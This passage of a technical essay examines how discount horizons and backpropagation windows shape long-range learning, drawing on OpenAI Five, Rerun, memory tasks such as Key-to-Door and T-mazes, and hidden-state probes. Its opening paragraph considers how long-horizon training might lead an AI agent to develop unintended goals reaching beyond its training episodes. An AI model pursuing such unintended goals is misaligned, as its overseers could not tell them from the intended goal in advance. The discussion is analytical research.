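In Carlsmith's view, training on month-long episodes gives an agent no direct reason to care about the distant future either, but it probably makes the agent more used to reasoning about late consequences, and so perhaps more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the month. Carlsmith admits to finding part of this intuition hard to justify. Alternatively, a supervisor with a long view can keep the episodes short and reward actions that seem likely to produce good results in a year. The supervisor's predictions, rather than the episode's length, then become the main limit on how far ahead the agent learns to look. These predictions are less precise than observed results. A supervisor may correctly foresee that a company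 will succeed in three years but miss the damage it does on the way, so training can't easily distinguish the intended goal from others that look the same in advance.

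## Experiments that changed how strongly delayed reward counts

OpenAI tested whether a network like OpenAI Five's can learn to work for rewards ten minutes away in a noisy game, because this can't be worked out from the formulas.

### Resuming OpenAI Five at longer horizons

Berner and colleagues started with an agent they had trained to a high level with a discount horizon of 180 seconds. They resumed its training several times, each time with a different horizon, up to a maximum they give as 6 to 12 minutes. For comparison, they also continued training at 180 seconds. They then measured how often each resulting agent beat the original. Win rates rose with the horizon up to the longest they tried, with diminishing returns.

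The comparison run matters because an agent that keeps training will probably beat its former self even if its horizon stays the same. Starting from a skilled agent was also important, because Berner and colleagues expected long-range planning in highly skilled agents but not in agents that had just begun to learn. This fits the theoretical result that the best planning horizon lengthens as an agent's estimates improve, which is presumably why OpenAI Five began with a horizon of 60 seconds.

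The agent got better at the game when OpenAI raised the discount factor so that rewards several minutes away counted for more, even though the backpropagation window was still only two seconds. The earlier discount factor, with a horizon of 180 seconds, had been limiting the agent's performance.

Berner and colleagues conclude that their training could assign credit accurately over long periods and learn to maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. The win rates support this only indirectly, because OpenAI trained the agent on a mixture of shaped rewards and a reward for winning, but tested it on winning alone. A longer horizon changes the balance of that mixture. A win ten minutes away counts for about 4% of its full value with a horizon of 180 seconds and for 43% with a horizon of 12 minutes, while gold collected now counts in full either way. The agent with the longer horizon therefore trains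 for something closer to what the test measures. It might win more games only because it gives less weight to gold and more to towers, which it can do without looking any further ahead during play. Its value function must still have learned that towers lead to wins, so some long-range learning took place during training.

For most rewards, the effective horizons in this experiment were also shorter than the stated ones. Heroes become so powerful late in a game that late rewards would have dominated the training, so OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by a factor that fell by 40% every ten minutes of game time. When the agent chooses between some gold now and the same amount later, this works exactly like additional discounting. For shaped rewards of a fixed size, it shortens the effective horizon from 3 minutes to 2.6, from 6 to 4.6, and from 12 to 7.4. Quadrupling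 the stated horizon from 3 to 12 minutes therefore less than tripled the effective horizon for these rewards, while the reward for winning kept the full horizon.

This may be part of the reason for the diminishing returns, but there are other possible explanations. Few decisions in Dota 2 may depend on anything more than several minutes away, or the shaped rewards may already have captured most of what the later game would bring. In either case, the agent had little left to gain from looking further ahead. It is also possible that looking further ahead would have improved some decisions, but the value function was too inaccurate for the agent to learn them. The win rates would look the same under all of these explanations.

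### A stronger agent with a shorter horizon

A month after the match against the world champions, OpenAI began training a second agent, called Rerun. Over OpenAI Five's ten months of training, the engineers had changed the network or the game more than twenty times, each time continuing from the existing parameters. They called this surgery. They trained Rerun mainly to see how an agent would do with the final network and game from the start, not to study horizons.

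Rerun used about a fifth as much computation for its training updates as OpenAI Five, and eventually won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version. Its discount horizon started at 180 seconds and never exceeded 360, whereas OpenAI Five's had reached 840.

The table shows the four changes OpenAI made during the run. Each took effect gradually over a day or two. TrueSkill rates agents based on game results. In OpenAI's version, an agent that acts at random has a rating of 0, a difference of about 8.3 points means the stronger agent wins 80% of the time, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions has a rating of 254.

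| Days of training | TrueSkill at that point | Change that began |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 210 | Heroes shared more of their rewards with teammates |
| 20 | 232 | Discount horizon rose from 180 to 360 seconds |
| 33 | 245 | A bonus for varied actions became smaller |
| 42 | 258 | The learning rate fell to a tenth of its previous value |

Rerun thus reached a rating of 232 before its horizon exceeded 180 seconds. Its rating continued to rise after that, but it had already been rising, and no parallel run stayed at 180 seconds for comparison. The table therefore doesn't show how much the longer horizon contributed.

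In the appendix on training settings, Berner and colleagues list the increase in horizon from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out not to matter, because Rerun worked without it. But in the main text they say they expected Rerun to keep improving, partly because they had not yet moved its horizon and learning rate to OpenAI Five's final values. They had planned to raise the horizon to 840 seconds, but stopped training once Rerun had done what they wanted.

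Both statements can be true if "not important" means "not necessary for this level of play", which Rerun does establish. It doesn't establish that the longer horizon was useless to OpenAI Five, because the two agents differed in many other ways. Rerun had the full-sized LSTM from its first day, while OpenAI Five began with an LSTM half as wide. Rerun also had the final set of observations from the start, including when Roshan appears, which OpenAI Five received only after three months. And OpenAI Five's long history seems to have left flaws in the network. An engineer discovered by accident that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues believe that training hadn't made this change because the shaped reward stayed about the same even though the agent won more often.

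That accident is also a reason for caution about the experiment with resumed training, because an agent's win rate can rise without any change in how much shaped reward it collects or how far ahead it looks. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence about foresight unless everything else is the same. The resumed runs came much closer to meeting that condition than the comparison with Rerun did, so they are better evidence that the horizon mattered. They also showed diminishing returns, so they are compatible with a small benefit from lengthening the horizon from 360 to 840 seconds, which Rerun's other advantages easily outweighed.

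Rerun also bears on Branwen's puzzle. With a horizon of 360 seconds, a benefit that arrives after 20 minutes has to be 28 times the sacrifice to be worthwhile, compared with about 4 times at 840 seconds. If beating the world champions had required sacrifices that pay off only after 20 or 30 minutes, Rerun, with so little incentive to make them, should have struggled against the agent that beat the champions, but it hardly ever lost. Either such sacrifices weren't essential, or their benefits began to arrive much sooner than they seemed to.

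### Reward only for winning or losing

Shaped rewards make it difficult to tell how far ahead any of these agents learned to look. If a team collects gold for ten minutes and then uses its stronger heroes to destroy the enemy base, it may have learned that gold leads to victory, or only that gold earns reward. Berner and colleagues also trained an agent that, instead of shaped rewards, received a single reward at the end of each game for winning or losing. They set its discount horizon to one hour so that the result would still count in the opening minutes. At the start of a 45-minute game, the result has about 47% of its full weight with this horizon, compared with about three ten-millionths with a horizon of 180 seconds.

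This was a small experiment by OpenAI's standards, and the agent learned much more slowly than one with shaped rewards. But it reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, high enough to consistently beat a hand-scripted bot rated about 100, which could beat beginners but not amateurs. The result surprised Berner and colleagues, who had considered shaped rewards important for successful training.

This run gives clearer evidence about long-range learning than the shaped runs do, because the agent received no reward for gold or towers. Any preference it had for one opening move over another had to come from the outcome of a game, which might be 20,000 steps away. Information about that outcome had to pass back through the value function across as many as 79 segments.

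It is less clear how much the agent learned about the early game. Berner and colleagues watched some of its games and thought it played less effectively at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights closer to the end. We would expect this if credit weakened as it passed back through the game, but also if most games between weak players are decided late, so that good early play rarely makes a difference. Either way, an agent can become much stronger than a scripted bot by being good at the part of the game nearest to the reward.

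OpenAI also changed both the rewards and the horizon from those of the comparison agent, which had shaped rewards and a horizon of 180 seconds, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing the shaped rewards from that of lengthening the horizon. No reported run combined the win-or-lose reward with a short horizon. Such an agent might have done badly, but mostly because the signal would be too faint to learn from. When the only reward comes at the end, a short horizon changes the agent's incentives only by favoring faster wins and slower defeats.

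### How much more data a longer horizon needs

The cost in data is easier to measure than the benefit in foresight. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated it with a deliberately artificial task. At each step the agent saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and received a reward of 1 if it named the digit correctly. The next digit was random, whatever the agent did. The best discount factor for this task is obviously zero, because an action affects only its own reward. Hilton and colleagues nevertheless made the learner credit each action with later rewards too. They set

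γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

and varied h, which they call the horizon length, from 1 to 256. (The discount horizon as defined earlier is (h + 1)/2 steps, so their longest was about 128.) They set λ, the smoothing factor for advantages, to 1, so that the learner used the actual rewards instead of relying on the value function after a few steps.

All the credit for later rewards is noise here, and we can calculate how much of it there is. A reward k steps later enters the calculation with weight γᵏ, so it contributes γ²ᵏ to the variance. Adding up all the later steps gives

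γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²) = (h + 1/h − 2)/4.

This is zero for h = 1 and grows in proportion to h when h is large. The variance of the learning signal therefore has a fixed part, from the task itself, and a part that grows roughly linearly with the horizon. A learner can compensate for twice the variance by averaging over twice as much data, so Hilton and colleagues predicted that the data needed to reach a given accuracy would be a constant plus a multiple of h.

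Hilton and colleagues counted how many steps networks of different sizes needed to reach 99% accuracy, to test whether that number grows linearly with the horizon. A straight line fitted the results well, except for short horizons and larger models. At very short horizons, the number of steps fell slightly as the horizon grew, which they attribute to poorly tuned settings.

OpenAI Five avoided most of this noise. With λ = 1 and its final discount horizon of 6,300 steps, the sum above would have been about 3,150. With λ = 0.95, the sum is about 9, however long the discount horizon. These numbers are only a rough guide because steps in a game of Dota 2 aren't independent, but they show how relying on the value function let OpenAI lengthen the horizon without noise overwhelming the learning signal.

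The digit experiment used a network without memory, so it is not direct evidence about LSTMs. Hilton and colleagues also trained LSTM agents on a one-against-one version of Dota 2, but there they varied the size of the network, not the horizon. To use computing power efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits with h = 1. They suggest that Dota 2's longer horizon explains part of the difference. Here "horizon" has a more general sense that depends on how long rewards are delayed relative to the actions the agent is currently learning. They think γ sets only an upper bound on this delay, which may grow during training because an agent first learns skills that bring quick feedback.

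This is speculation at the end of a technical discussion, but it distinguishes between the delays an agent can learn from and the delays it has learned from, which the phrase "training horizon" tends to merge. An agent with a 14-minute discount horizon can learn from consequences 14 minutes away, but it may spend months learning to aim attacks and dodge spells, with rewards that arrive within a second or two.

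Hilton and colleagues left out the problem of finding the reward. When the reward is hard to find, the amount of data needed can grow much faster. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a language model must get every step of a long problem right and is rewarded only for a correct final result. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in 35% of its attempts, but a hundred steps in only about one attempt in 38,000. It then learns nothing from almost every attempt, and the amount of data it needs per update grows exponentially with the number of steps. Training on short problems first, or rewarding each correct step, removes the exponential growth.

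The Dota agent that learned only from wins and losses avoided this problem because it played mostly against itself. Every finished game has a winner, so even a very bad player sees equal numbers of wins and losses in self-play, and its opponents improve only as fast as it does. Single-player tasks don't have this property, so it is risky to generalise from OpenAI's success to other long tasks.

The effect of a longer horizon also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a setting of a search program as it ran. When some runs of the search took much longer than others, a conventional discount factor below 1 consistently made the agents worse. With γ = 1, an algorithm based on Q-learning learned good policies, while PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, had trouble with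 the variance. Extensive tuning of PPO's other settings made its training more stable but didn't produce an effective policy.

An agent can also adjust its horizon as it learns. Agent57, an LSTM agent that DeepMind presented in 2020, was the first program to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a widely used Atari collection. Before each game, a controller picked one policy from a family, favouring those that had recently scored well. Each policy had its own discount factor, so the agent could use a short horizon in one game and a long one in another. But each policy also had its own setting for how much it explored, so Agent57's overall score doesn't show how much the choice of horizon contributed.

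Branwen had looked for an experiment that changed only the length of a task. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) have since done this with language models in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They built tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions a solution required. Greater length alone made training severely unstable, because the models found rewards less often and it was harder to tell which actions had earned them. On problems such as Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, it helped to shorten the tasks by bundling several steps into one action or dividing the goal into subgoals. Models trained this way could often solve longer versions that they had not seen in training. However, *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found much less of this transfer to longer tasks.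 A small language model that had learned four-step tasks perfectly, by imitating correct solutions, solved a quarter of the eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. Models can evidently solve longer tasks than those they were trained on, but training on short tasks doesn't guarantee this.

### Rewards that arrive after the discount horizon

Win rates, game scores and the amount of data needed are indirect evidence about planning. An agent may score better because it aims better, explores more or values towers correctly, none of which requires it to look further ahead. To measure reward delay, a researcher needs a task that rewards a particular action only after a known time, and then has to check whether the agent learns to take that action.

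Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues built several tasks of this kind in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018). Each has three phases. In the first, the agent can take a useful action but gets no reward for it. In the second, it spends 30 seconds collecting apples, which do give reward. In the third, it can earn a further reward only if it took the useful action in the first. The agents acted 15 times a second, so the second phase separated the useful action from its reward by about 450 steps.

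In the Key-to-Door task, the agent can pick up a key in the first phase, collect apples for reward in the second, and use the key to open a door in the third. The agent doesn't need memory to act well, because heading for the door is the best choice at the end whether or not it has the key. It does need to learn that picking up the key matters. An ordinary LSTM agent learned this with γ = 1, but only when the reward from the apples varied little from game to game. The more that reward varied, the less reliably the agents learned to get the reward behind the door.

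Hung and colleagues explain this with a ratio of signal to noise. With γ = 1, the learner credits picking up the key with everything that happens afterwards, including 30 seconds of apples. If the total from the apples varies a lot, the extra reward behind the door is hard to detect. For the early action, the ratio is approximately

(size of the average learning signal)² / (C × variance of the apple reward + other variance),

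where C doesn't depend on the rewards. A discount factor below 1 reduces the noise, but also the weight of the reward behind the door. With γ = 0.96, a discount horizon of 25 steps or 1.67 seconds, that reward would count for about a hundred-millionth of its value by the time it reached the key. So an agent may fail to learn a long-delayed benefit because the horizon is too short, or because a long horizon lets in too much noise from everything in between.

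In Dota 2, a team that prepares for a fight ten minutes later will meanwhile gain and lose gold, health and perhaps several heroes. These events add noise to the learning signal, yet OpenAI Five benefited from a horizon of many minutes, while simpler LSTM agents failed over 30 seconds. One likely reason is scale. Hung and colleagues note that the usual remedy for noise is to average over more data, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio in direct proportion, and at its peak OpenAI Five averaged almost three million time steps in a single update. Its value function also removed much of the noise, and its shaped rewards meant that many useful actions earned something long before the game ended. Nobody has measured these contributions separately.

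Another task shows that an agent's memory can reach much further than its discount horizon. In Passive Visual Match, the agent first faces a coloured square for five seconds, then collects apples for 30 seconds, and finally has to choose the square of the same colour from four. It only has to see the square in the first phase, and the reward comes soon after the final choice. An agent with γ = 0.96 solved this, although it had to remember the colour for about 18 times its discount horizon. It could do so because Hung and colleagues gave it a separate memory, in which it stored a summary of every step and later looked up the relevant one. They also trained it to reconstruct what it had seen from these summaries, which encouraged it to record the colour before it was needed. An LSTM agent without this memory did little better than chance, and the journal version of the paper (Hung and colleagues,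 2019) describes its performance as effectively chance.

When the agent had to look for the square itself in a small maze, a short horizon limited what it learned. With γ = 0.96, the agent with the separate memory never learned to search. It scored slightly better than chance because it sometimes came across the square by accident and then remembered it. It could use the information half a minute later but had no incentive to look for it. It did learn to search when γ was close to 1 and the apples were worth nothing. When the apples were worth one point each, an agent with a discount horizon of 500 steps, or 33 seconds, began to learn the task slowly. When they were worth five points each, none of the standard agents learned it.

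Hung and colleagues then got around the discount factor with Temporal Value Transport, a method that uses the agent's own memories. Suppose an agent happened to pick up the key and now stands in front of the door. To predict whether it will get the reward, it recalls the moment when it took the key. If the recall is strong enough, the learning algorithm adds part of the value predicted at the door to the reward recorded for that earlier moment. Picking up the key then counts as if it had been rewarded immediately, and the apples in between no longer matter. The algorithm does this only for moments more than one discount horizon in the past, since ordinary learning handles more recent ones.

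With this addition, the agent learned to fetch the key and to search for the square, even when the apples were valuable. It also learned to search when the delay was 60 seconds. In a longer task, it had to pick up a key, collect apples, open a door to see a coloured square, collect more apples and then choose the matching square. It solved this task reliably, while the other agents didn't try to get the key.

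Hung and colleagues write that discounting limits an agent's behaviour to roughly a multiple of the discount horizon. Their own agent is an exception, because its training used another mechanism to carry distant rewards back to earlier steps despite discounting. It still didn't need to plan any more than the agent in the corridor of 1,000 rooms did, because after training its value function was already high in the first phase.

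## Experiments that changed how far the learning signal travels back

The LSTM agent that Hung and colleagues tested couldn't remember a colour for 30 seconds, even though the reward came soon after the choice that depended on the colour. A short backpropagation window could cause this kind of failure. OpenAI did not report testing different windows in Dota 2. OpenAI Five, Rerun and the standard settings for the smaller experiments all used 16 steps, and Berner and colleagues write that they settled many details of the system for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. The evidence on the window's effect comes from much smaller agents in other games.

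### Removing the cut

Real-time recurrent learning, a method from the 1980s, works forwards through time instead of backwards. At every step it updates a record of how each weight has affected the present memory. For a single memory value c and a single weight w, the record S is

S(t) = (direct effect of w on c at step t) + ∂c(t)/∂c(t−1) × S(t−1).

The second term carries all the earlier effects, back to the start of the episode, so the learner never has to truncate them. But in an ordinary recurrent network with N units, the record contains on the order of N³ numbers, and each update takes on the order of N⁴ operations. With 4096 units, the size of OpenAI Five's LSTM, that is about 70 billion numbers and 280 trillion operations per step.

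Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, made the method practical by simplifying the LSTM. Each memory value in their version depends on its own previous value but not directly on the previous values of the others, which reduces the computation to the order of N². They could then train pairs of agents that differed only in whether the learner truncated the gradient.

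The experiments used two tasks in a three-dimensional environment. In one, the agent has to pick the object that doesn't match one it saw earlier, and an episode lasts about 100 steps. In the other, a water maze, it has to find a hidden platform and later return to it, and an episode lasts about 1,000 steps. The table gives average scores over three training runs. Its first column gives the length of the stretch of play used for each update, which is also the window of the truncated agents.

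| Steps | Object task, truncated | Object task, full gradient | Water maze, truncated | Water maze, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5 | 61.8 | 15.8 | 40.2 |
| 50 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 52.3 |
| 100 | 61.7 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 54.8 |

Comparisons are fair only within a row, because moving down a column changes more than the window. Longer stretches also mean fewer updates and more observed reward before the learner relies on its value function, which is why the full-gradient agents also improve down the column even though they have no window.

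The effect of window length depends on the task. A ten-step window lowered the score by 12% in the object task and by 61% in the water maze. At 50 steps, the difference had almost disappeared in the object task, but even a 100-step window seems to have lowered the water maze score by about a sixth. This last figure is the least certain because the scores varied a good deal between the three runs.

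Results on Chaser, a game similar to Pac-Man in which power pellets work for a limited time, were similar to those on the object task. The full gradient did better than truncation to five steps, but not better than truncation to 50. On five Atari games, the full gradient did at least as well as truncation to 50 steps, except in Ms. Pac-Man, where it did slightly worse. Irie and colleagues conclude that only the water maze required an untruncated gradient. In the other tasks, whatever the agent had to remember fitted into a window short enough to be practical for training.

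The same test was not feasible on an ordinary LSTM because the full calculation takes too much computation. With a 100-step window in the water maze, the simplified network did no worse than an ordinary LSTM, scoring 45.6 against 37.6. The test also left out the part of the network that processes images, which always learned from truncated gradients.

### Lengthening the window

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues at DeepMind (*Agent57*, 2020) doubled the window from 80 to 160 steps in Agent57 and in R2D2, the earlier LSTM agent it builds on. They tested this on ten Atari games that had been hard for previous agents. With the longer window, the agents learned more slowly at first but more stably, and ended with slightly higher scores. The largest gain was in Solaris, a space game.

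Two of the ten games separate the effects of the window and the discount factor fairly well. In Skiing, the only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the total time, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. R2D2 surpassed the human benchmark there once it had a discount factor of 0.9999, or a discount horizon of 10,000 steps, although no window in these experiments was longer than 160 steps. A skier doesn't need to remember much, because the gates already missed don't affect how best to take the next one. Solaris is one of the few Atari games that Irie and colleagues single out as not fully observable from the last four frames, so it makes sense that a longer window would help most there, though this is an interpretation of two games. Agent57 also calculates its learning targets over the same sequences, so doubling the sequence length meant the targets included more observed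 reward, which may explain some of the improvement.

Longer windows also tend to make the data in each update less varied, a drawback unrelated to memory. The computation in one update is roughly proportional to the number of sequences times their length, so for the same computation, longer sequences mean fewer of them, and neighbouring steps from one game tend to be alike. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) added R2D2's way of training on sequences to a newer Atari agent, BTR, and tested several sequence lengths and batch sizes. The addition alone made the agent worse, but the results improved as the batches grew. At its peak, OpenAI Five learned from 184,320 windows of 16 steps in each update. With windows of 256 steps and the same amount of data, it would have had 11,520.

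### What the network remembers when a window opens

An LSTM can learn to keep a memory for longer than its training window if each window starts with the hidden state left by the previous one. This was fairly easy to arrange in OpenAI Five. It is harder in an agent like R2D2, which learns from stored games, because each training sequence can start in the middle of a game and needs a suitable initial hidden state.

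Starting each training sequence from an empty memory is simplest, but then nothing from before the sequence can affect the training. Replaying the whole game up to that point would be slow. The learner can also store the hidden state the agent had at the time, but an older version of the network produced it, and the current version may use the same numbers differently. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the R2D2 agent. They restored the stored state and then ran the network through the first part of the sequence without learning from it, a "burn-in" that gives the memory time to adjust. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on the standard set of 57 Atari games, although it also differed from earlier agents in other ways.

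In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), the R2D3 agent started each 80-step training sequence with an empty memory, used the first 40 steps as burn-in and learned from the other 40. Its memory during training therefore never went back more than 80 steps. Restoring stored hidden states brought no improvement, either because the tasks required no older memory or because the stored states were too out of date to help.

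OpenAI Five had much less of this problem because it learned from recent games. Berner and colleagues aimed for data no more than one iteration behind the current network, and they used each sample about once. A hidden state recorded during play would still have represented nearly the same information to the network when the learner received it.

### Remembering for a long time and waiting for a reward

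A longer window can help only if the learning signal still reaches the earlier steps. Bakker showed this in 2001 in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, using a very small agent in a T-shaped maze. At the start of a corridor, the agent sees a sign that tells it whether to turn north or south at the far end. Every position along the corridor looks the same, so the agent has to remember the sign until it reaches the turn. The correct turn earns 4 points and the wrong one loses 0.1.

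Bakker varied the corridor from 5 to 70 steps and trained ten agents at each length. The LSTM had only three memory cells, but all ten agents succeeded at every length up to 50, and the success rate fell gradually after that. Bakker trained the LSTM with a variant of real-time recurrent learning, in which the signal travelled back through the memory cells without shrinking and without a cut-off, although it went only one step back through the rest of the network. Two alternatives succeeded only in much shorter corridors. One was a simpler recurrent network trained with backpropagation through time, whose learning signal could in principle also reach the sign but shrank at every step. The other had a single bit of memory that it could switch on and off, but no gradient for learning when to do so. *Recurrent policy gradients* (2010) later used the same kind of maze to test LSTM agents whose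 updates could depend on any earlier event, and found that they outperformed other methods.

In the maze, however, the agent has to remember the sign for the length of the corridor and also wait that long for its reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines separate measures for memory and for delayed reward. The memory length of a policy is the smallest number of recent steps that determines its choice of action. The credit assignment length of a situation is the smallest n for which the best action brings more reward over the next n steps than any worse action does. This length is 1 if the benefit of the best action appears at once, and T if it appears only at the end of an episode of T steps.

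They then built two versions of the maze. In the passive version, the agent sees the sign at the start and receives a small penalty at every step when it is behind schedule. It has to remember the sign for the whole episode, but it learns immediately whether it is moving correctly. In the active version, the sign is one step to the left of the start. The agent must first walk away from the goal to read it, and this detour brings no benefit until the final turn.

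Ni and colleagues compared LSTM agents with transformer agents, which can look up earlier observations directly instead of compressing them into a hidden state. Both kinds had access to the whole episode in training, so neither was limited by a short training window. The table also includes their versions of Passive Visual Match and Key-to-Door, two tasks from Hung and colleagues.

| Task | How long the agent must remember | How long a good action takes to pay off | LSTM | Transformer |
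|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | Whole episode | 1 step | Falters at 250 steps | Succeeds up to 1,500 steps |
| Passive Visual Match | Whole episode | At most 18 steps | Close to guessing in long episodes | Slightly better, but still close to guessing |
| Active T-maze | Whole episode | Whole episode | Fails at 250 steps | Fails at 250 steps |
| Key-to-Door | Short | Whole episode | Rarely succeeds at 250 steps | Rarely succeeds at 250 steps |

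In the passive maze at 250 steps, the LSTM agents did worse than an agent with no memory could do by walking to the end and guessing. Truncation can't be the reason, because the learning signal could travel back through the whole episode. LSTMs evidently have trouble learning to remember over such distances even without truncation. In the longest episodes of Passive Visual Match, about 30% of the LSTM training runs broke down because the gradients stopped being valid numbers.

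The active maze shows that an agent with a good memory can still fail to learn which early actions lead to later rewards. The transformer agents could remember a sign for 1,500 steps, yet they didn't learn to take one step left to read it when the benefit was 250 steps away. Transformers with more layers did better at delays of around 100 steps, but not at the longer ones.

The maze agents couldn't learn from a reward 250 steps away, even though their windows were as long as the task. OpenAI Five had a window of only 16 steps, yet it improved when it learned from rewards thousands of steps away. The comparison is very uneven, since the maze agents trained for at most ten million steps, fewer than OpenAI Five went through in four gradient steps at its peak. Still, a long window wasn't enough for the maze agents to learn from late rewards, and OpenAI Five did so without one. Learning from late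 rewards depends on the value function, the discount factor, the noise and the amount of data.

### Why two seconds could be enough in Dota 2

Another of Bakker's experiments resembles Dota 2 more closely than the mazes do. An agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The left and right controls were swapped in half of the episodes, and the agent could see whether they were swapped only during the first 50 steps. The agent's discount horizon was just 20 steps. Two of ten LSTM agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely with either arrangement, and the other eight kept it up for hundreds or thousands of steps. The simpler recurrent network never kept the pole up for much longer than the first 50 steps.

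The LSTM could remember for thousands of steps here, although it began to fail at 60 or 70 in the maze. Bakker points out that the pole task starts with short delays. A beginner drops the pole almost at once, so it has to remember the arrangement of the controls only briefly. As the agent improves, each episode lasts longer and so must the memory. The maze has no easy version to start with. The arrangement of the controls also matters at every step of the pole task, while the sign in the maze matters only once. The experiment shows what makes a long memory easier to learn, but it doesn't show that a short window would have been enough, because these agents didn't have one.

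The Dota 2 agent had little to remember, because each observation covered everything its team could see. Berner and colleagues note that a human player has to click on different parts of the map to gather the same information, and then remember what was there. The timers OpenAI added to the inputs covered neutral monsters, bounties and runes (temporary power-ups), as well as Roshan.

The game can also store a plan. Ni and colleagues list a task called Repeat First, in which the agent must keep repeating the first thing it saw for up to 831 steps. They estimate that the best policy needs a memory of only two steps, because the agent can copy its own last action. Similarly, a Dota team that has begun to gather around an enemy tower doesn't have to remember that it decided to attack. The heroes' positions are in the observation, and if attacking was the best choice a second ago, it probably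 still is. This may also have helped the five heroes act together. Their hidden states were separate, but their observations were nearly identical, so each hero could independently arrive at the same plan, and do so again at the next step.

A team must still keep track of some things it can't see, such as where a hidden enemy was heading or whether an opponent has just used a powerful ability that takes minutes to recharge. These affect the expected reward immediately, so a network can learn to remember them more easily. There are also easy cases to learn from, like the early falls of the pole. Enemies often vanish for a second and reappear, and a network that has learned to track them for one second may continue to do so for ten.

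This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI didn't test it by hiding some of the observations or by lengthening the window. A two-second window was enough to beat the world champions at Dota 2, but a longer one might still have helped. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is another case of long-term play with a short window and a rich view. The whole board is always visible, and networks learned to play with a window of 20 steps.

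### A game that would expose the limit

The card game of pairs is close to the kind of task needed. Players turn over two cards at a time, keep them if they match and otherwise turn them face down again. Ni and colleagues class a version of it as needing a long memory but no waiting for reward. Like the code for the locked door, the picture on a card makes no difference to the expected score when the player first sees it, and becomes useful only when the matching card turns up.

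An agent with a short window could probably still learn the ordinary game, because some cards' partners appear within a turn or two, and the same skill works over longer gaps. To test the limit, we could add a rule that keeps each card's partner unavailable for a hundred turns. With a window of 16 turns, no update would connect storing a picture with using it, so the agent could learn to store pictures only by luck. An agent with a window of more than a hundred turns could learn the connection, although the LSTMs in the passive maze suggest that it might still fail.

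OpenAI could have run a similar test in Dota 2 by removing the inputs that give the timing of Roshan and the runes, then resuming training of the same agent with windows of 16 and 256 steps, much as it resumed training with different discount horizons. If the window limits what the network learns to remember, the agent trained with 16-step windows should arrive at Roshan or the runes at the wrong time more often. But it should be just as willing to give up gold now for a tower that falls ten minutes later, provided it can see everything it needs to judge the trade.

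## Predicting OpenAI Five's next moves from its hidden state

A team's positions on the map can reflect much of its plan, which leaves the agent less to remember. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that the LSTM's memory was one of the few things that could keep the agent's actions consistent over long stretches of a game and should therefore contain its plans. Raiman and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state that could often predict which tower the team would attack 30 to 90 seconds later. They call this planning. The predictions are good evidence that the hidden state contained information about events well beyond the two-second backpropagation window, but much weaker evidence that it contained intentions.

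### How the probes learned

Each probe was a small network that received the hidden state at one moment. Some probes predicted which enemy buildings a hero would help destroy, which part of the map it would reach, whether it would soon kill or die, how much gold it would collect, and how rich it would be compared with its teammates. Others predicted which of the team's own buildings would fall and whether the team would win.

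The probes learned alongside the agent, but their training signal stopped at the hidden state, so the LSTM didn't learn to make the predictions easier. Berner and colleagues mention one exception, the win prediction, which for historical reasons sent a weak signal back into the LSTM. The wealth prediction also affected play, but through a script that used it to decide which heroes should buy items for the whole team.

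The learner received play in segments of 34 seconds, and a tower that falls a minute from now is in a later segment. Raiman and colleagues therefore needed labels for events that the learner hadn't yet seen. For an event such as the fall of a tower, they defined the label at step t as

yₜ = max(γ·yₜ₊₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and γᵀ when the event is T steps away. For quantities that add up, such as rewards for kills, they used the sum yₜ = γ·yₜ₊₁ + xₜ instead.

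If the segment ends before anything happens, the probe's prediction at the boundary replaces the missing label. Suppose a tower falls 100 steps into a segment. With the paper's γ of 1 − 1/900, the label at the start of that segment is 0.89. The segment before it contains no falling tower, so at first its labels are close to whatever the untrained probe outputs. Once the probe has learned to output 0.89 in situations like the one at the boundary, the earlier segment's labels are discounted back from 0.89, reaching 0.67 at its start, 47 seconds before the tower falls. The agent's value function learns about distant rewards by the same kind of bootstrapping.

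### What the probes could detect

This γ gives the probes a discount horizon of 900 steps, or two minutes. It is separate from the agent's own discount factor and limits how early a probe can give a clear signal. The table shows what a perfect probe would output at different times before a tower falls.

| Time until the tower falls | Output if the attack is certain | Output if it has a 50% chance |
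|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 30 s | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 60 s | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 90 s | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 5 min | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The output combines how soon an event will happen and how likely it is into one number. A tower that is certain to fall in 90 seconds gets almost the same number as one with a 50% chance of falling in 10 seconds.

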